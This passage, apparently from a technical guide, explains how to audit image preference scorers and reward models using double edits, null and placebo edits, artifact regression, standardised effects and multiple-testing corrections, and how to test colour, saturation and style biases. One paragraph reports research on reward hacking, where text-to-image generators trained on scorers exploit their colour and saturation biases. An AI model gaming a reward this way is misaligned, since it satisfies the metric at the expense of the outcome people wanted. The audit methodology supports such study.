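Under the proof's assumption, the editor replaces ξ with a random draw from a fixed distribution, whichever direction the edit goes. The second pass therefore makes a fresh draw from the same distribution instead of adding a new error to the old one.

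The assumption about the scorer is that ξ contributes to the score separately from the attribute:

r = f(x, W, Z) + g(x, ξ)

For an image that starts without the attribute, the double edit then has the expected value

f(x, 1, Z) + average of g − f(x, 0, Z) − average of g = f(x, 1, Z) − f(x, 0, Z)

The average of g is the same on both sides, so it cancels, leaving the true effect of the attribute for that image. The derivation is the same for images that start with the attribute.

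Additivity can fail even when the editor behaves the same way in both directions. Suppose the factor is age, and smoothing adds 0.3 to the score of an old face but only 0.1 to the score of a young one. Comparing the old and young versions then favours the old face by an extra 0.2, and editing twice doesn't remove it. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can work, and don't argue that every rewriter and reward model meets them.

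### How well it works on text

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed attributes whose true effect they knew. In one experiment, they measured the effect of a film review starting with a vowel, which should be close to zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrects typos without being asked.

One review that started with a vowel and had 30% of its words misspelled scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version starting with a consonant scored −5.6, and the version changed back to start with a vowel also scored −5.6. The single rewrite therefore gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, while the double rewrite gives 0. For a clean review that started with a consonant, the three scores were −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1, so the single rewrite gives 0 and the double rewrite gives −0.1. As the researchers increased the share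 of misspelled words, the difference of group means and the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it. A balanced sample would not have corrected the single-rewrite estimate, because only one group had typos to fix.

In another experiment, they treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length. They drew samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length was increasingly correlated with sentiment. The share of long reviews went from half of each group in the first sample to all of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones in the last. The difference of group means changed greatly between samples. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, though those from the single rewrite became gradually more negative. In a similar experiment with 5,148 answers, they measured the effect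 of helpfulness while varying its correlation with complexity. The true effect was unknown but should not have depended on the sampling, and the double-rewrite estimates again varied least.

Image auditors could use this last test by resampling their base images so that, for example, glasses appear with studio lighting in 50%, 70% and then 90% of cases. If the estimated effect of glasses rises with the percentage, it still includes some of the effect of lighting.

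For reward models in actual use, the difference of group means was much larger than the double-rewrite estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" attributed to reward models may come from comparing groups of texts. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60 in total.

Typos are nearly the ideal case for the method, because the first pass corrects them and leaves the second nothing to fix. Other rewriting errors may depend on the direction of the edit. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model gave direct rewrites an average score of 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute and 7.97 for removing one. A more guided rewriting method narrowed the gap, with averages of 9.60 and 9.32.

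The attribute must also make sense for every item. When Reber and colleagues changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the question ended up with the phrase "annoyingly the same size". Asking an image editor to remove the smile from a person seen from behind would cause a similar problem, so the sample should exclude such images.

### Do image editors meet the assumptions?

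No published audit of an image scorer appears to have used the double edit. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026), for example, uses single edits. It edits street photographs and subtracts the original's score from the edited image's, using a scorer trained on people's judgments of which street looks safer. A vision-language model first checks that each edit is realistic and limited to the intended place. But if the editor also makes every street look slightly cleaner, the score difference would include the effect of that change too.

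The double edit would remove some image artifacts very well. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of an image. The model almost always cropped the picture on the first pass, apparently because it can only produce certain output sizes. An edited copy would therefore be framed differently from the original, but two edited copies would usually share the same crop. For the same reason, the researchers measured later damage against the first copy instead of the original.

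Other errors accumulate. *I2E* (2026) models repeated editing as

y⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = y⁽ᵗ⁾ + ε⁽ᵗ⁾

where ε⁽ᵗ⁾ is the error from pass t. After two passes the image contains the sum of two errors, whereas under RATE's assumption it contains only one. In the worked example, a second full dose of smoothing would give the image edited back a score of 5.6. The double edit would then give 5.5 − 5.6 = −0.1, which has the wrong sign. In that example, the double edit beats the single edit only if the second pass adds less than the first.

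There is good evidence that image editors make a new error at each pass. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) told editors to leave an image unchanged and measured drift each time. They also tested sequences of real edits, with GPT-4o judging whether each edit followed the instruction and preserved the rest of the image. Between the first and second edits, the success rate fell from 97% to 91% for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, from 97% to 85% for FLUX.2-klein-base and from 99% to 77% for the original Nano Banana. Each edit had a new instruction, so some of the drop may come from harder requests.

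The size of the error also depends on the state of the input image, which conflicts with treating the error as a fresh draw. *FreqEdit* (2025) reports that FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image stay reliable for about five edits in a row, but that subjects were deformed by the third edit when the source image was slightly blurred or sharpened first. An image that has already been through an editor once may be similarly fragile, though most of these studies are concerned with far more than two passes. In one example in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), the look of the scene was largely preserved after two edits by Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and visible damage appeared later.

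Better editors reduce the problem, but studies disagree on how much. Zhao and colleagues found no lasting visual collapse in GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana Pro over 100 sessions of ten edits. Tang and colleagues found that Nano Banana Pro's copies degraded quickly after about 5 to 10 passes. Tang's source images were mostly several times larger than Zhao's, and GPT-4o may have overlooked fine noise that a person would see at full size. Tang and colleagues also tried edits that should cancel out, such as mirroring an image twice or removing the colour and restoring it, and quality declined just as it did with plain copying.

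Training image editors on their own outputs helps mainly with long sequences of edits. Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026) do this in *ACEdit*, as does Zhao's team. In tests by Zhao's team, it raised Qwen-Image-Edit-2511's success on the fifth edit from 24% to 51%, but it did not help with double edits, since success on the second edit went from 91% to 90%.

An auditor can't assume that added damage lowers the score. Tang and colleagues ran 21 common measures of image quality on the copies, and none consistently rated the later, noisier ones below the first. On one image, the BRISQUE score, where lower is better, improved from 34.1 for the clean original to −9.8 after 20 copies. These measures aren't preference scorers, but they show that an automatic score can improve while the picture visibly gets worse.

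Errors can also depend on the attribute itself. Image editors lighten the skin in portraits of Black and Indian people more often than in portraits of White people (see the previous section). Seo and colleagues also found that edits changed the person's apparent race in 14% of cases for portraits of Indian people and 1% for portraits of White people. If the attribute is race, the editing pass towards one group and the pass back start from different kinds of face, so they may introduce different errors.

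The most direct check is to run the scorer on null edits, which ask for the value a₀ that the image already has:

u₁ = r(E(y, a₀)) − r(y)

u₂ = r(E(E(y, a₀), a₀)) − r(E(y, a₀))

Under RATE's assumption, u₂ averages zero. In the worked example where the second pass adds a further 0.1, u₁ is 0.3 and u₂ is 0.1, so an auditor would know that the single edit is unreliable and the double edit is off by about 0.1. But a request to change nothing may disturb the picture less than a real edit, so a small u₂ suggests but doesn't prove that the double edit is accurate.

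### Editing one base image towards each value

The comparison with a null edit, described in the previous section, avoids the second pass by editing the same base image once towards each value:

r(E(y, 1)) − r(E(y, 0))

In the worked example, an image that starts without the attribute scores 5.5 when edited to have it and 5.3 when edited to stay as it is. The difference is 0.2, which is correct, and accumulated damage can't affect it.

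However, an editor can copy the source more closely in the null edit, so smoothing might add only 0.1 to that image's score instead of 0.3. The estimate would then be 5.5 − 5.1 = 0.4 for an image that starts without the attribute and 5.3 − 5.3 = 0 for one that starts with it. The average over both kinds of image is again 0.2, so a balanced sample helps here too.

When a factor has more than two values, an auditor can get a cleaner comparison by comparing two edited versions with each other. In the FOCUS dataset from Haodong Chen and colleagues, for example, an auditor can start from a photograph of a White man and compare the version showing a Black man with the one showing an East Asian man. Both edits had to change the man's race, so neither version has the advantage of being a mere copy, though the two edits can still cause different unintended changes. For images, this design is usually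 better than the double edit because it needs the same number of edits and every version is only one edit from the original.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit disturbs the image in a comparable way but leaves the factor alone. The auditor measures its effect on the score and subtracts it:

effect = average change from the real edit − average change from the placebo

With the numbers above, the real edit adds 0.5, a placebo adds 0.3, and the difference is 0.2. The subtraction assumes that the placebo disturbs the image as much as the real edit does. Like the double edit, it also assumes that the disturbance and the attribute contribute separately to the score.

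The easiest placebo for an instruction-based editor is to ask the same editor to preserve the picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used this placebo while measuring how much a vision-language model's answers depend on an object in the image. On 500 examples, removing an object with Qwen-Image-Edit shifted the model's answer probabilities by an average of 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking the editor to change nothing shifted them by 0.035. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the shifts were 0.138 and 0.079, respectively. Removing the object clearly had an effect, but the placebo shift was over a third as large without step-by-step reasoning and more than half as large with it. These shifts have no sign, so unlike changes in a reward score they can't cancel across images, and subtracting the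 averages gives only a rough estimate of the object's own effect.

A closer match applies the same operation to a part of the image that doesn't matter. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested whether vision-language judges use the images they receive. They edited each image so that a false statement about it became true, and measured how often the judge's verdict changed. They then subtracted the rate of change after a harmless re-encoding of the image. A score of 0 means that the judge ignores the image, and 1 means that it uses the image perfectly. When they replaced the re-encoding with a stricter placebo, in which the inpainting tool repainted an irrelevant region, the scores moved by only 0.025 on average for eight judges and 0.040 for a ninth, so traces of inpainting had little effect on those judges.

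Mingyang Xu (2026) used the same idea in an audit of skin lightness, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*. Xu shifted the lightness of everything except the skin, and for two scorers the penalty was about as large as for shifting the skin itself. Xu also rotated hues and blurred the images. These placebos can show that a scorer reacts to disturbance in general, but they don't provide an exact amount to subtract, because a change such as a 20-degree hue rotation has no equivalent in units of lightness.

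Repeating the audit with a different editor serves a similar purpose, because two unrelated editors should leave different traces. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removed objects with Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based editor, then remade all 1,306 edited scenes with an older inpainting model of a different type. The main difference between people and 19 vision-language models remained. This check could still miss a fault that both editors share, such as smoothing the filled area.

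An effect near zero may mean that the edit was too faint for the scorer to detect. Khanbayov and Kurban describe a judge that scored 0.00 on 22 questions, as if it had ignored the images, although it detected the same kind of error every time in the unedited pictures. If the scorer takes a prompt, the auditor can check for this by naming the attribute in the prompt. If "a person wearing glasses" doesn't raise the score of the version with glasses relative to the one without, a zero effect under a neutral prompt is weak evidence of how the scorer treats visible glasses.

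### Regression on a measured artifact

If the auditor can measure an unwanted change, regression can separate it from the factor. Xu fits

score = α + β · factor + γ · artifact

with a separate α for each base image. Here β is the effect of the factor when the artifact stays constant, and γ is the effect of the artifact. For changes in lightness, Xu's artifact measure was the share of skin pixels that the shift pushed beyond the displayable range. For changes in body width, it was the largest distance by which the edit moved any pixel horizontally, divided by the width of the image.

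The method works only if the artifact and the factor vary separately. Suppose an auditor widens a body by 10% in one image and 20% in another, which produces distortions of 0.05 and 0.10. Distortion is half the added width in both images. A scorer that deducts 1 point per unit of added width and nothing for distortion therefore gives the same scores as one that deducts 2 points per unit of distortion and nothing for width. Adding more images doesn't help if distortion is still half the added width in all of them.

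Making bodies narrower as well as wider partly helps. Both edits add distortion but change width in opposite directions, so the regression can detect a steady preference for wider or narrower bodies. It still can't distinguish a dislike of distortion from a preference for the original width, since both predict the highest score for the unedited image. Xu had this problem and a faulty width measure that barely responded to the edits, and so didn't treat the result as a measurement of bias about body size.

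Regression also adjusts only for the artifacts the auditor measured. If a filter makes skin look plastic but the auditor records only clipped pixels, β still includes the effect of the plastic look. The main advantage of a placebo edit or a double edit is that it can also remove the effects of unmeasured artifacts.

### Scores on different scales

An effect of 0.2 can be large for one scorer and trivial for another. HPSv2's scores differ by a factor of 100 depending on whether the software applies the scaling constant T, and even two scorers with similar average scores may differ in how widely their scores vary.

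Xu's results show how raw units can mislead. On real faces, the difference in score between lightening and darkening the skin was 0.032 for LAION-Aesthetics and 0.0022 for HPSv2, about 15 times smaller. But when Xu used each scorer to choose the best of four versions, HPSv2 shifted the average skin tone by 4.3 degrees on a standard colour scale and LAION-Aesthetics by only 0.2. Choosing the best of four depends only on the order of the scores, so the units don't matter. Xu nevertheless calls HPSv2 practically insensitive to these changes in lightness because its raw effects are small.

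The usual remedy is to divide the effect by the ordinary variation in scores between images:

standardised effect = average d / standard deviation of scores across unedited images

Suppose glasses add 0.2 to the scores from scorer A, which have a standard deviation of 1.0, and 0.02 to those from scorer B, which have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standardised effects are 0.2 and 0.4, so glasses matter twice as much to B's rankings even though they add less to its raw scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an image that gains 0.4 standard deviations from an edit will score higher than a randomly chosen unedited one about 61% of the time, compared with 56% for a gain of 0.2. Reber and colleagues also report standardised effects, using a common measure called Cohen's d.

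The unedited images should resemble those among which the scorer will choose, such as several images generated for the same prompt for best-of-n selection, or a broad sample of the collection for filtering a web collection. Scores usually vary less among images for one prompt, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the same raw effect look larger. The auditor should not divide by the standard deviation of d. If glasses add almost exactly 0.01 to every image's score, the result is huge because the effect is consistent, even if 0.01 almost never changes a ranking.

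For scorers trained with the Bradley–Terry rule, the auditor can convert the score difference to a preference probability. A difference of 0.2 in favor of the version with the attribute gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) = 0.55, so the scorer predicts that people would pick that version 55% of the time. The difference must be on the scale used in training. If a CLIP-type scorer was trained with T = 100 but the software reports plain cosines, a difference of 0.002 must be multiplied by 100 to get 0.2. The formula doesn't apply to the LAION-Aesthetics predictor or VQAScore, because neither was trained on choices between images.

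Each d should be converted to a probability before averaging. If half the pairs have d = 2 and the other half d = −1.6, the average d is 0.2, which converts to 55%. Converting first gives 88% and 17%, which average to 52%. These percentages are the scorer's predictions about people, not people's actual choices.

### Graded edits and the shape of the response

An auditor can apply several doses of some factors, such as lightness or saturation, to each base image and plot the average change in score from the original. A straight-line slope can hide the pattern, for example if the score changes by −0.002 × dose², so that the original scores highest and any shift lowers the score.

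| Doses tested | Score changes | Slope per unit |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −10, 0 | −0.8, −0.2, 0 | +0.04 |
| −10, 0, +10 | −0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0 |
| 0, +10, +20 | 0, −0.2, −0.8 | −0.04 |

The scorer is the same in every row, but the auditor would report that it favours higher values, lower values or neither, depending on the doses. Xu therefore summarises each curve with one number for how far the score falls at the two ends and another for the difference between the ends. A large fall with little difference means the scorer penalises the change in either direction, while a clear difference suggests that it prefers one direction.

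The horizontal axis should show the measured dose where possible. Given an instruction such as "slightly darker", an editor may shift lightness by 4 units in one photograph, by 12 in another, and not at all in a third. Plotting all three at the same dose would obscure the shape of the curve.

### Uncertainty and repeated testing

Seven versions of one portrait don't provide seven independent pieces of evidence. They share a face, a background and a camera, and the scorer may respond unusually to any of these. The auditor should therefore treat the base image as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Xu had 1,470 real images, made from 210 photographs at seven doses each. The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, then works as follows:

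1. Draw 210 photographs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all seven versions of each photograph drawn, and recompute the effect.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Resampling the 1,470 images separately would break up the pairs and treat related images as independent, which can change the conclusions. A pilot study by Xu used 311 video frames of only 62 athletes. When each frame was counted separately, body shape appeared to affect the scores from PickScore and ImageReward. Neither effect was statistically significant after the scores were averaged for each person.

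Sometimes the base images are related too. Xu's 54 generated faces fall into nine groups, one for each combination of three scenes and three random seeds, with each group rendered at six skin tones. Confidence intervals that treat the 54 faces as independent may be too narrow. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* had a similar structure in one of its datasets, where 2,466 edited examples came from 561 photographs. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the photograph as the unit, their main result held in all 16 comparisons.

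Discarding bad edits can also change the result, because the images that remain may not be typical. That study kept only 36% to 41% of its candidate edits after automatic checks, so its averages apply to scenes with an object that is easy to remove. Auditors can report results with and without such a filter. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of models that judge image edits, repeated its analysis using only the images that passed both quality checks. All 24 effects that were significant in both analyses kept the same direction.

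Audits often involve many tests. That study measured 50 effects, from ten kinds of change on five judges. If all 50 true effects were zero, the usual 5% threshold would produce 2.5 false findings on average. The study uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. With m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / m. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and declares that p-value and all smaller ones significant.

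For example, four tests have thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. If their p-values are 0.004, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.20, the first three results count as significant because the third p-value is below its threshold, even though the second is above its own. In Xu's main set of 36 tests, the procedure reduced the number of significant results from 22 to 20.

The correction works only if the auditor includes every test, not just the interesting ones. Seven population groups form 21 pairs, and the pair with the largest gap will often look significant by chance. If the 21 tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.014 or lower about a quarter of the time. Xu found a p-value of 0.014 when testing whether LAION-Aesthetics responded differently to lighter versus darker skin in photographs of East Asian people than in photographs of Indian people. Xu then shuffled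 the group labels many times and checked how often the largest gap between any two of the seven groups was at least as big as the real one. The paper's text gives a p-value of 0.422 for this test and its results table gives 0.155, but neither is close to significant.

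## Changing colour, brightness and artistic style

An auditor can change the colours of a photograph with arithmetic on its pixels, which leaves every object in place. A colour test therefore introduces few unwanted changes, and the auditor can calculate most of them in advance. Turning the photograph into a cartoon redraws the whole picture, so a style test introduces many more unwanted changes and is hard to interpret unless the auditor also varies the prompt.

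### Raising saturation without darkening the image

Image files usually store a pixel as red, green and blue (RGB) values from 0 to 255. To change saturation, software converts these into coordinates that treat colourfulness separately, and the choice of coordinates affects the result. The best-known set is HSV, short for hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the three channels, and saturation is

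S = (largest − smallest) / largest

*Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025), which describes software for processing camera images, adjusts saturation with

S′ = min(S · (1 + α), 1)

where α is the strength. Take an orange-brown pixel, (200, 120, 80). Its saturation is 120/200 = 0.6, and α = 0.3 raises that to 0.78. The largest channel stays at 200, so the smallest has to fall to 200 × (1 − 0.78) = 44. To keep the hue, the middle channel must stay a third of the way from the smallest to the largest, so it falls from 120 to 96. The new pixel is (200, 96, 44).

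Two channels went down and none went up, so the pixel is darker. Luma, a rough measure of brightness equal to 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, falls from about 139 to 121. The drop depends on the hue. Under the same edit, a blue pixel, (80, 120, 200), loses 21% of its luma, compared with 13% for the orange one. A grey pixel loses none. In a beach photograph, the sky would darken more than the sand.

CIELAB avoids most of this. Its L coordinate is lightness, while a and b carry the colour, and the distance from grey, √(a² + b²), is the chroma. Multiplying a and b by 1.3 makes the pixel more colourful at the same L. YCbCr, the coordinates used in JPEG files, works similarly. *Refine-IQA* (2025), which trains a model to judge image quality, scales the two colour channels around their neutral value of 128:

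Cb′ = 128 + (Cb − 128) · s, and the same for Cr

| Version of the pixel | RGB | Luma | CIELAB lightness | CIELAB chroma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (200, 120, 80) | 139 | 58 | 45 |
| HSV saturation × 1.3 | (200, 96, 44) | 121 | 53 | 61 |
| CIELAB chroma × 1.3 | (214, 113, 61) | 137 | 58 | 58 |
| YCbCr colour × 1.3 | (218, 114, 62) | 139 | 59 | 59 |

Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 for the extra colour and takes off 0.3 for the darkening. A test in HSV would show no effect of saturation, while a test in CIELAB would show an effect of 0.3. Running both tests takes little compute, and a clear difference between their results suggests that the scorer responds to brightness.

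### Clipping

A large increase in colour can produce values that a screen cannot show. Tripling the colour of the same pixel in YCbCr gives (321, 81, −39), which software clips to (255, 81, 0). This lowers the luma from 139 to 124, although the method is supposed to preserve it. In HSV, saturation cannot exceed 1, so tripling it gives every pixel with a saturation above one third the same value of 1. Petals with saturations of 0.4 and 0.9 become equally saturated, and the flower loses some of its shading.

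*Refine-IQA* multiplies HSV saturation by factors from 3 to 64, because it needs obvious distortions for its model to recognise. An auditor looking for a mild preference would do better with factors such as 0.7, 0.85, 1, 1.15 and 1.3. A setting called vibrance also reduces clipping by boosting muted colours more:

S′ = min(S · (1 + α · (1 − S)), 1)

With α = 0.3, a saturation of 0.2 rises by 24% and one of 0.6 by 12%. For α up to 1, the result never exceeds 1, so the cap never applies. The drawback is that the percentage increase now varies across the picture and is smallest where the colours are already strong.

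Whichever method is used, the measured dose is the average chroma after clipping. It also helps to report the share of clipped pixels at each step. Keeping the heavily clipped images helps too, because discarding them would leave mostly dull-coloured photographs.

### Brightness, contrast and sharpness

These edits also affect colour. Multiplying all three channels by 1.2 turns the example pixel into (240, 144, 96). Its HSV saturation is still 0.6, but its CIELAB chroma has risen from 45 to 52. A contrast edit moves each channel away from a middle value m:

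c′ = m + k · (c − m)

With m = 128 and k = 1.2, the pixel becomes (214, 118, 70), and its saturation rises from 0.60 to 0.67. A scorer that gives higher scores to saturated colours could therefore appear to reward contrast. Applying either edit only to L, while keeping a and b fixed, removes most of the problem.

The usual way to sharpen an image is to compare it with a blurred copy of itself:

c′ = blurred + (1 + α) · (c − blurred)

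This is the contrast formula with the local average in place of m. At an edge between 120 and 140, where the blurred copy has 130 on both sides, α = 0.5 moves the two values to 115 and 145. *Refine-IQA*'s mildest over-sharpening, α = 2, moves them to 100 and 160. Sharpening amplifies noise and compression artifacts by the same factor. Its effective strength also depends on image size, because scorers shrink large images. Ma and colleagues resized HPSv3's training images to 448 × 448 pixels, and sharpening that is obvious in a photograph several thousand pixels wide may largely disappear at that size.

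Before testing a real scorer, an auditor can try the edits on a simple one whose response is known. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (2023) trained a model to colour black-and-white photographs, using a handmade "colorfulness" reward. The reward multiplies the share of pixels with a² + b² above 10 by the variety of hues in the image. Scaling a and b by the same number leaves every hue unchanged, so it can change the reward only by changing the share of pixels above the threshold. The example pixel's a² + b² is nearly 2,000, far above the threshold. In a photograph that is colourful throughout, a mild increase in chroma should therefore leave the reward unchanged. If the reward changes, clipping has probably shifted some hues or the code has a mistake.

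### Published tests of saturation

*Guidance Matters* (2026), a paper about flaws in the evaluation of image generators, appears to contain the only published experiment that changes the saturation of individual images and measures how preference scorers respond. It took 20 photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, changed each to several saturation levels, and computed the Spearman correlation between saturation level and score for each photograph. This correlation uses only the order of the scores and equals 1 if the score rises with every increase in saturation.

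| Scorer | Significant positive correlation | Positive but not significant | No significant positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 14 photographs | 1 | 5 |
| ImageReward | 14 photographs | 2 | 4 |

Chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so both scorers do tend to rate more saturated versions higher. The size of the effect is unknown, because a rank correlation ignores how much the scores change. The result also doesn't show that the scorers favour unnaturally strong colour. Suppose an auditor tests 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the original saturation, and the score rises up to 100% and then drops slightly at 125%. The correlation is 0.94, which is significant, even though the scorer rates the original photograph above the oversaturated one. The levels above 100% need a separate analysis.

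People seem to dislike images with a very wide or very narrow range of colours. In *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025), observers deliberately made images uglier, sometimes by changing the saturation, and the low-rated examples include both extremes. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show which range people rate highest, but a scorer that always rewarded more colour would at some point disagree with people's ratings.

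There appears to be no published saturation test of this kind for PickScore, HPSv3 or the newer scorer from Ban and colleagues, and no published contrast test for any scorer. Testing Ban and colleagues' scorer on saturation would be especially interesting because it would show whether the random colour changes in its training worked. The next section returns to Xu's hue rotations and blurs, and a later section covers changes to brightness and gamma for vision-language judges.

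Even a small effect of colour on the score could matter in training. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, gives nearly the same score to different images made for one prompt. Common training methods divide each score difference by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If that standard deviation is 0.002, a saturation effect of 0.002 becomes a difference of 1.

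### What trained generators suggest about colour

Most of the evidence on colour comes from training a generator on a scorer's preferences and looking at what it then produces. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for inpainting with two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, producing 16 candidates for each masked image and prompt. A scorer picked the best and worst candidates, and training made the generator more likely to produce images like the best. The resulting images had bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours when the scorer was HPSv2, but were dim, simple and muted when it was PickScore.

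*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, used GPT-4 to rate the outputs. For BrushNet, the colour ratings were 81.3 after training on HPSv2 and 70.6 after training on PickScore. For FLUX.1 Fill they were 71.0 and 69.8, so the gap was about a tenth as large. The comparison omits colour ratings for the untrained generators, so it is unclear whether PickScore muted the colours or HPSv2 intensified them.

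Yuan and colleagues also looked for the cause in the human votes, using 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the winning images 4.1 points higher than the losing ones on colour and 1.4 points higher on brightness. In PickScore's data, the differences were −0.2 and 0.0. Yuan and colleagues consider these results a natural explanation of both scorers' preferences. The explanation fits HPSv2 well, but differences so close to zero would suggest that PickScore has no colour preference, rather than a preference for muted images.

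Other training results for HPSv2 are similar. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro on an HPS scorer and got unrealistic, over-saturated pictures, even when they added an object detector as a second reward. The reports on PickScore conflict. When Ma and colleagues used it to select and refine images from four generators, the colours became excessively saturated. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that training exploits biases toward purple in PickScore, reddish tones in HPSv2 and overexposure in ImageReward.

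A controlled test could help to resolve the conflict. The 16 candidates differ in lighting, composition and detail as well as colour, so PickScore may have favoured simple compositions that happened to be muted. An auditor could take outputs from both BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, change only the chroma in steps, and run both scorers on every version. If PickScore's scores fell steadily as chroma rose, the preference for muted colour would be real. If they barely changed, something else in the images was responsible. The scores could also peak at moderate chroma. Training would then mute a vivid generator and add colour to a plain one, which might explain part of the disagreement, since Shen, Yuan and colleagues describe BrushNet's output as vibrant and FLUX.1 Fill's as plain.

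### Style and subject in existing art

Existing pictures are poorly suited to measuring a model's preference for a style, because artists in different styles choose different subjects. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION-Aesthetics predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. On WikiArt, the median score was 5.87 for Realism, 5.50 for Cubism and 4.96 for Abstract Expressionism. By subject, it was 5.97 for cityscapes, 5.90 for portraits and 4.94 for abstract paintings. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more. The researchers note that these subjects are common in realist, romantic and impressionist art.

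They interpret the results as a bias towards realism, and suggest that the predictor rates photorealism highly because most of its training images were photographs. About 60% of the training images came from the photography contest site. But some of their figures fit a broader preference for recognisable scenes at least as well. Impressionism's median score was 5.89, slightly higher than Realism's. Of the 177 museum images that scored 6.5 or more, 60 are Japanese woodblock prints, with flat colours and drawn outlines, and only 15 are photographs. In the museum's photography department, 8% of images scored 6 or more, compared with 21% in European Paintings, though old photographs are often faded, which may have lowered their scores. Salvador Dalí's median was only 5.17, although he often painted impossible scenes with near-photographic precision.

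A few artists also have a large influence on the totals. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of cityscapes, made 376 of the WikiArt images that score 6.5 or above, roughly one in six. If the predictor gives higher scores because of something particular to their work, that would raise the figures for both their styles and cityscapes.

The audit is good evidence of which art a filter would keep. At a threshold of 6.5, this predictor would discard every African, Islamic and Egyptian work in the museum's collection. The audit can't show how much of that is due to style, because many of those works are objects photographed by the museum, and the predictor scores flat pictures higher. To measure the effect of style, an auditor would have to render the same scenes in several styles and compare the scores.

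### Two styles under two prompts

A matched pair of a photograph and a cartoon of the same fox still differs in more than style. The cartoon has less texture, flatter colours and perhaps a less recognisable fox. For scorers that use a prompt, the auditor can learn more by scoring both images under a prompt for each style. The numbers here are invented:

| Prompt | Photograph | Cartoon | Photograph minus cartoon |
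|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a fox" | 8.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 |
| "a cartoon of a fox" | 6.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |

Let L be the scorer's fixed liking for the photograph and K the credit it gives for following the prompt. The prompt for a photo favours the photograph, and the prompt for a cartoon counts against it by the same amount, so

L + K = 3.0

L − K = 0.5

Adding the equations gives L = 1.75, and subtracting them gives K = 1.25. This scorer gives credit for the requested style, but its bias toward photographs is larger, so it scores the photograph higher even when the user asked for a cartoon. In general, a scorer ranks the right style higher under both prompts only if K is larger than the absolute value of L.

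One prompt is not enough to show what needs correcting in a scorer. A scorer with L = 0.5 and K = 0 would also prefer the photograph by 0.5 under the cartoon prompt. The first scorer needs a weaker preference for photographs, while the second needs to respond to the requested style, which it ignores. With two prompts, the differences should be taken within each row, because a scorer may give every image a higher score under one of the prompts. Comparing one image's scores across the prompts would include that effect.

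K is also more trustworthy than L. If the cartoon has lost detail and this lowers its score by 0.4 under either prompt, the loss adds 0.4 to L and cancels out of K. L therefore reflects every difference between this photograph and this cartoon, and the auditor needs to test many scenes with more than one editing tool before calling it a style preference.

For CLIP-type scorers, the two numbers have a simple form. With text vectors t₁ and t₂ for the two prompts, and image vectors v₁ for the photograph and v₂ for the cartoon,

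L = T · ½(t₁ + t₂) · (v₁ − v₂)

K = T · ½(t₁ − t₂) · (v₁ − v₂)

The "fixed" preference depends on the average of the two text vectors, so it can change if the auditor replaces the fox with a church. The auditor should repeat the test with many subjects.

Partial versions of this design exist. *FouRA* (2024) gives an example where HPSv2.1 scores a cat picture low because it lacks the origami style in the prompt, which suggests that K is above zero in that case. Shen, Li and colleagues score the same image twice with HPSv2.1, adding "Realistic photo" to the prompt once and "CG Render" once, and take the difference. Training FLUX.1-dev on such rewards with a new optimisation method raised the share of images that annotators rated excellent for realism from 8.2% to 38.9%. The same method without the paired prompts reached only 5.9%, so the prompt text evidently gives considerable control over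 style.

Ban and colleagues saw a drift towards photorealism under prompts for cartoons. This would be expected if L were larger than K, but they did not publish the four scores needed to test whether it is.

### Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture

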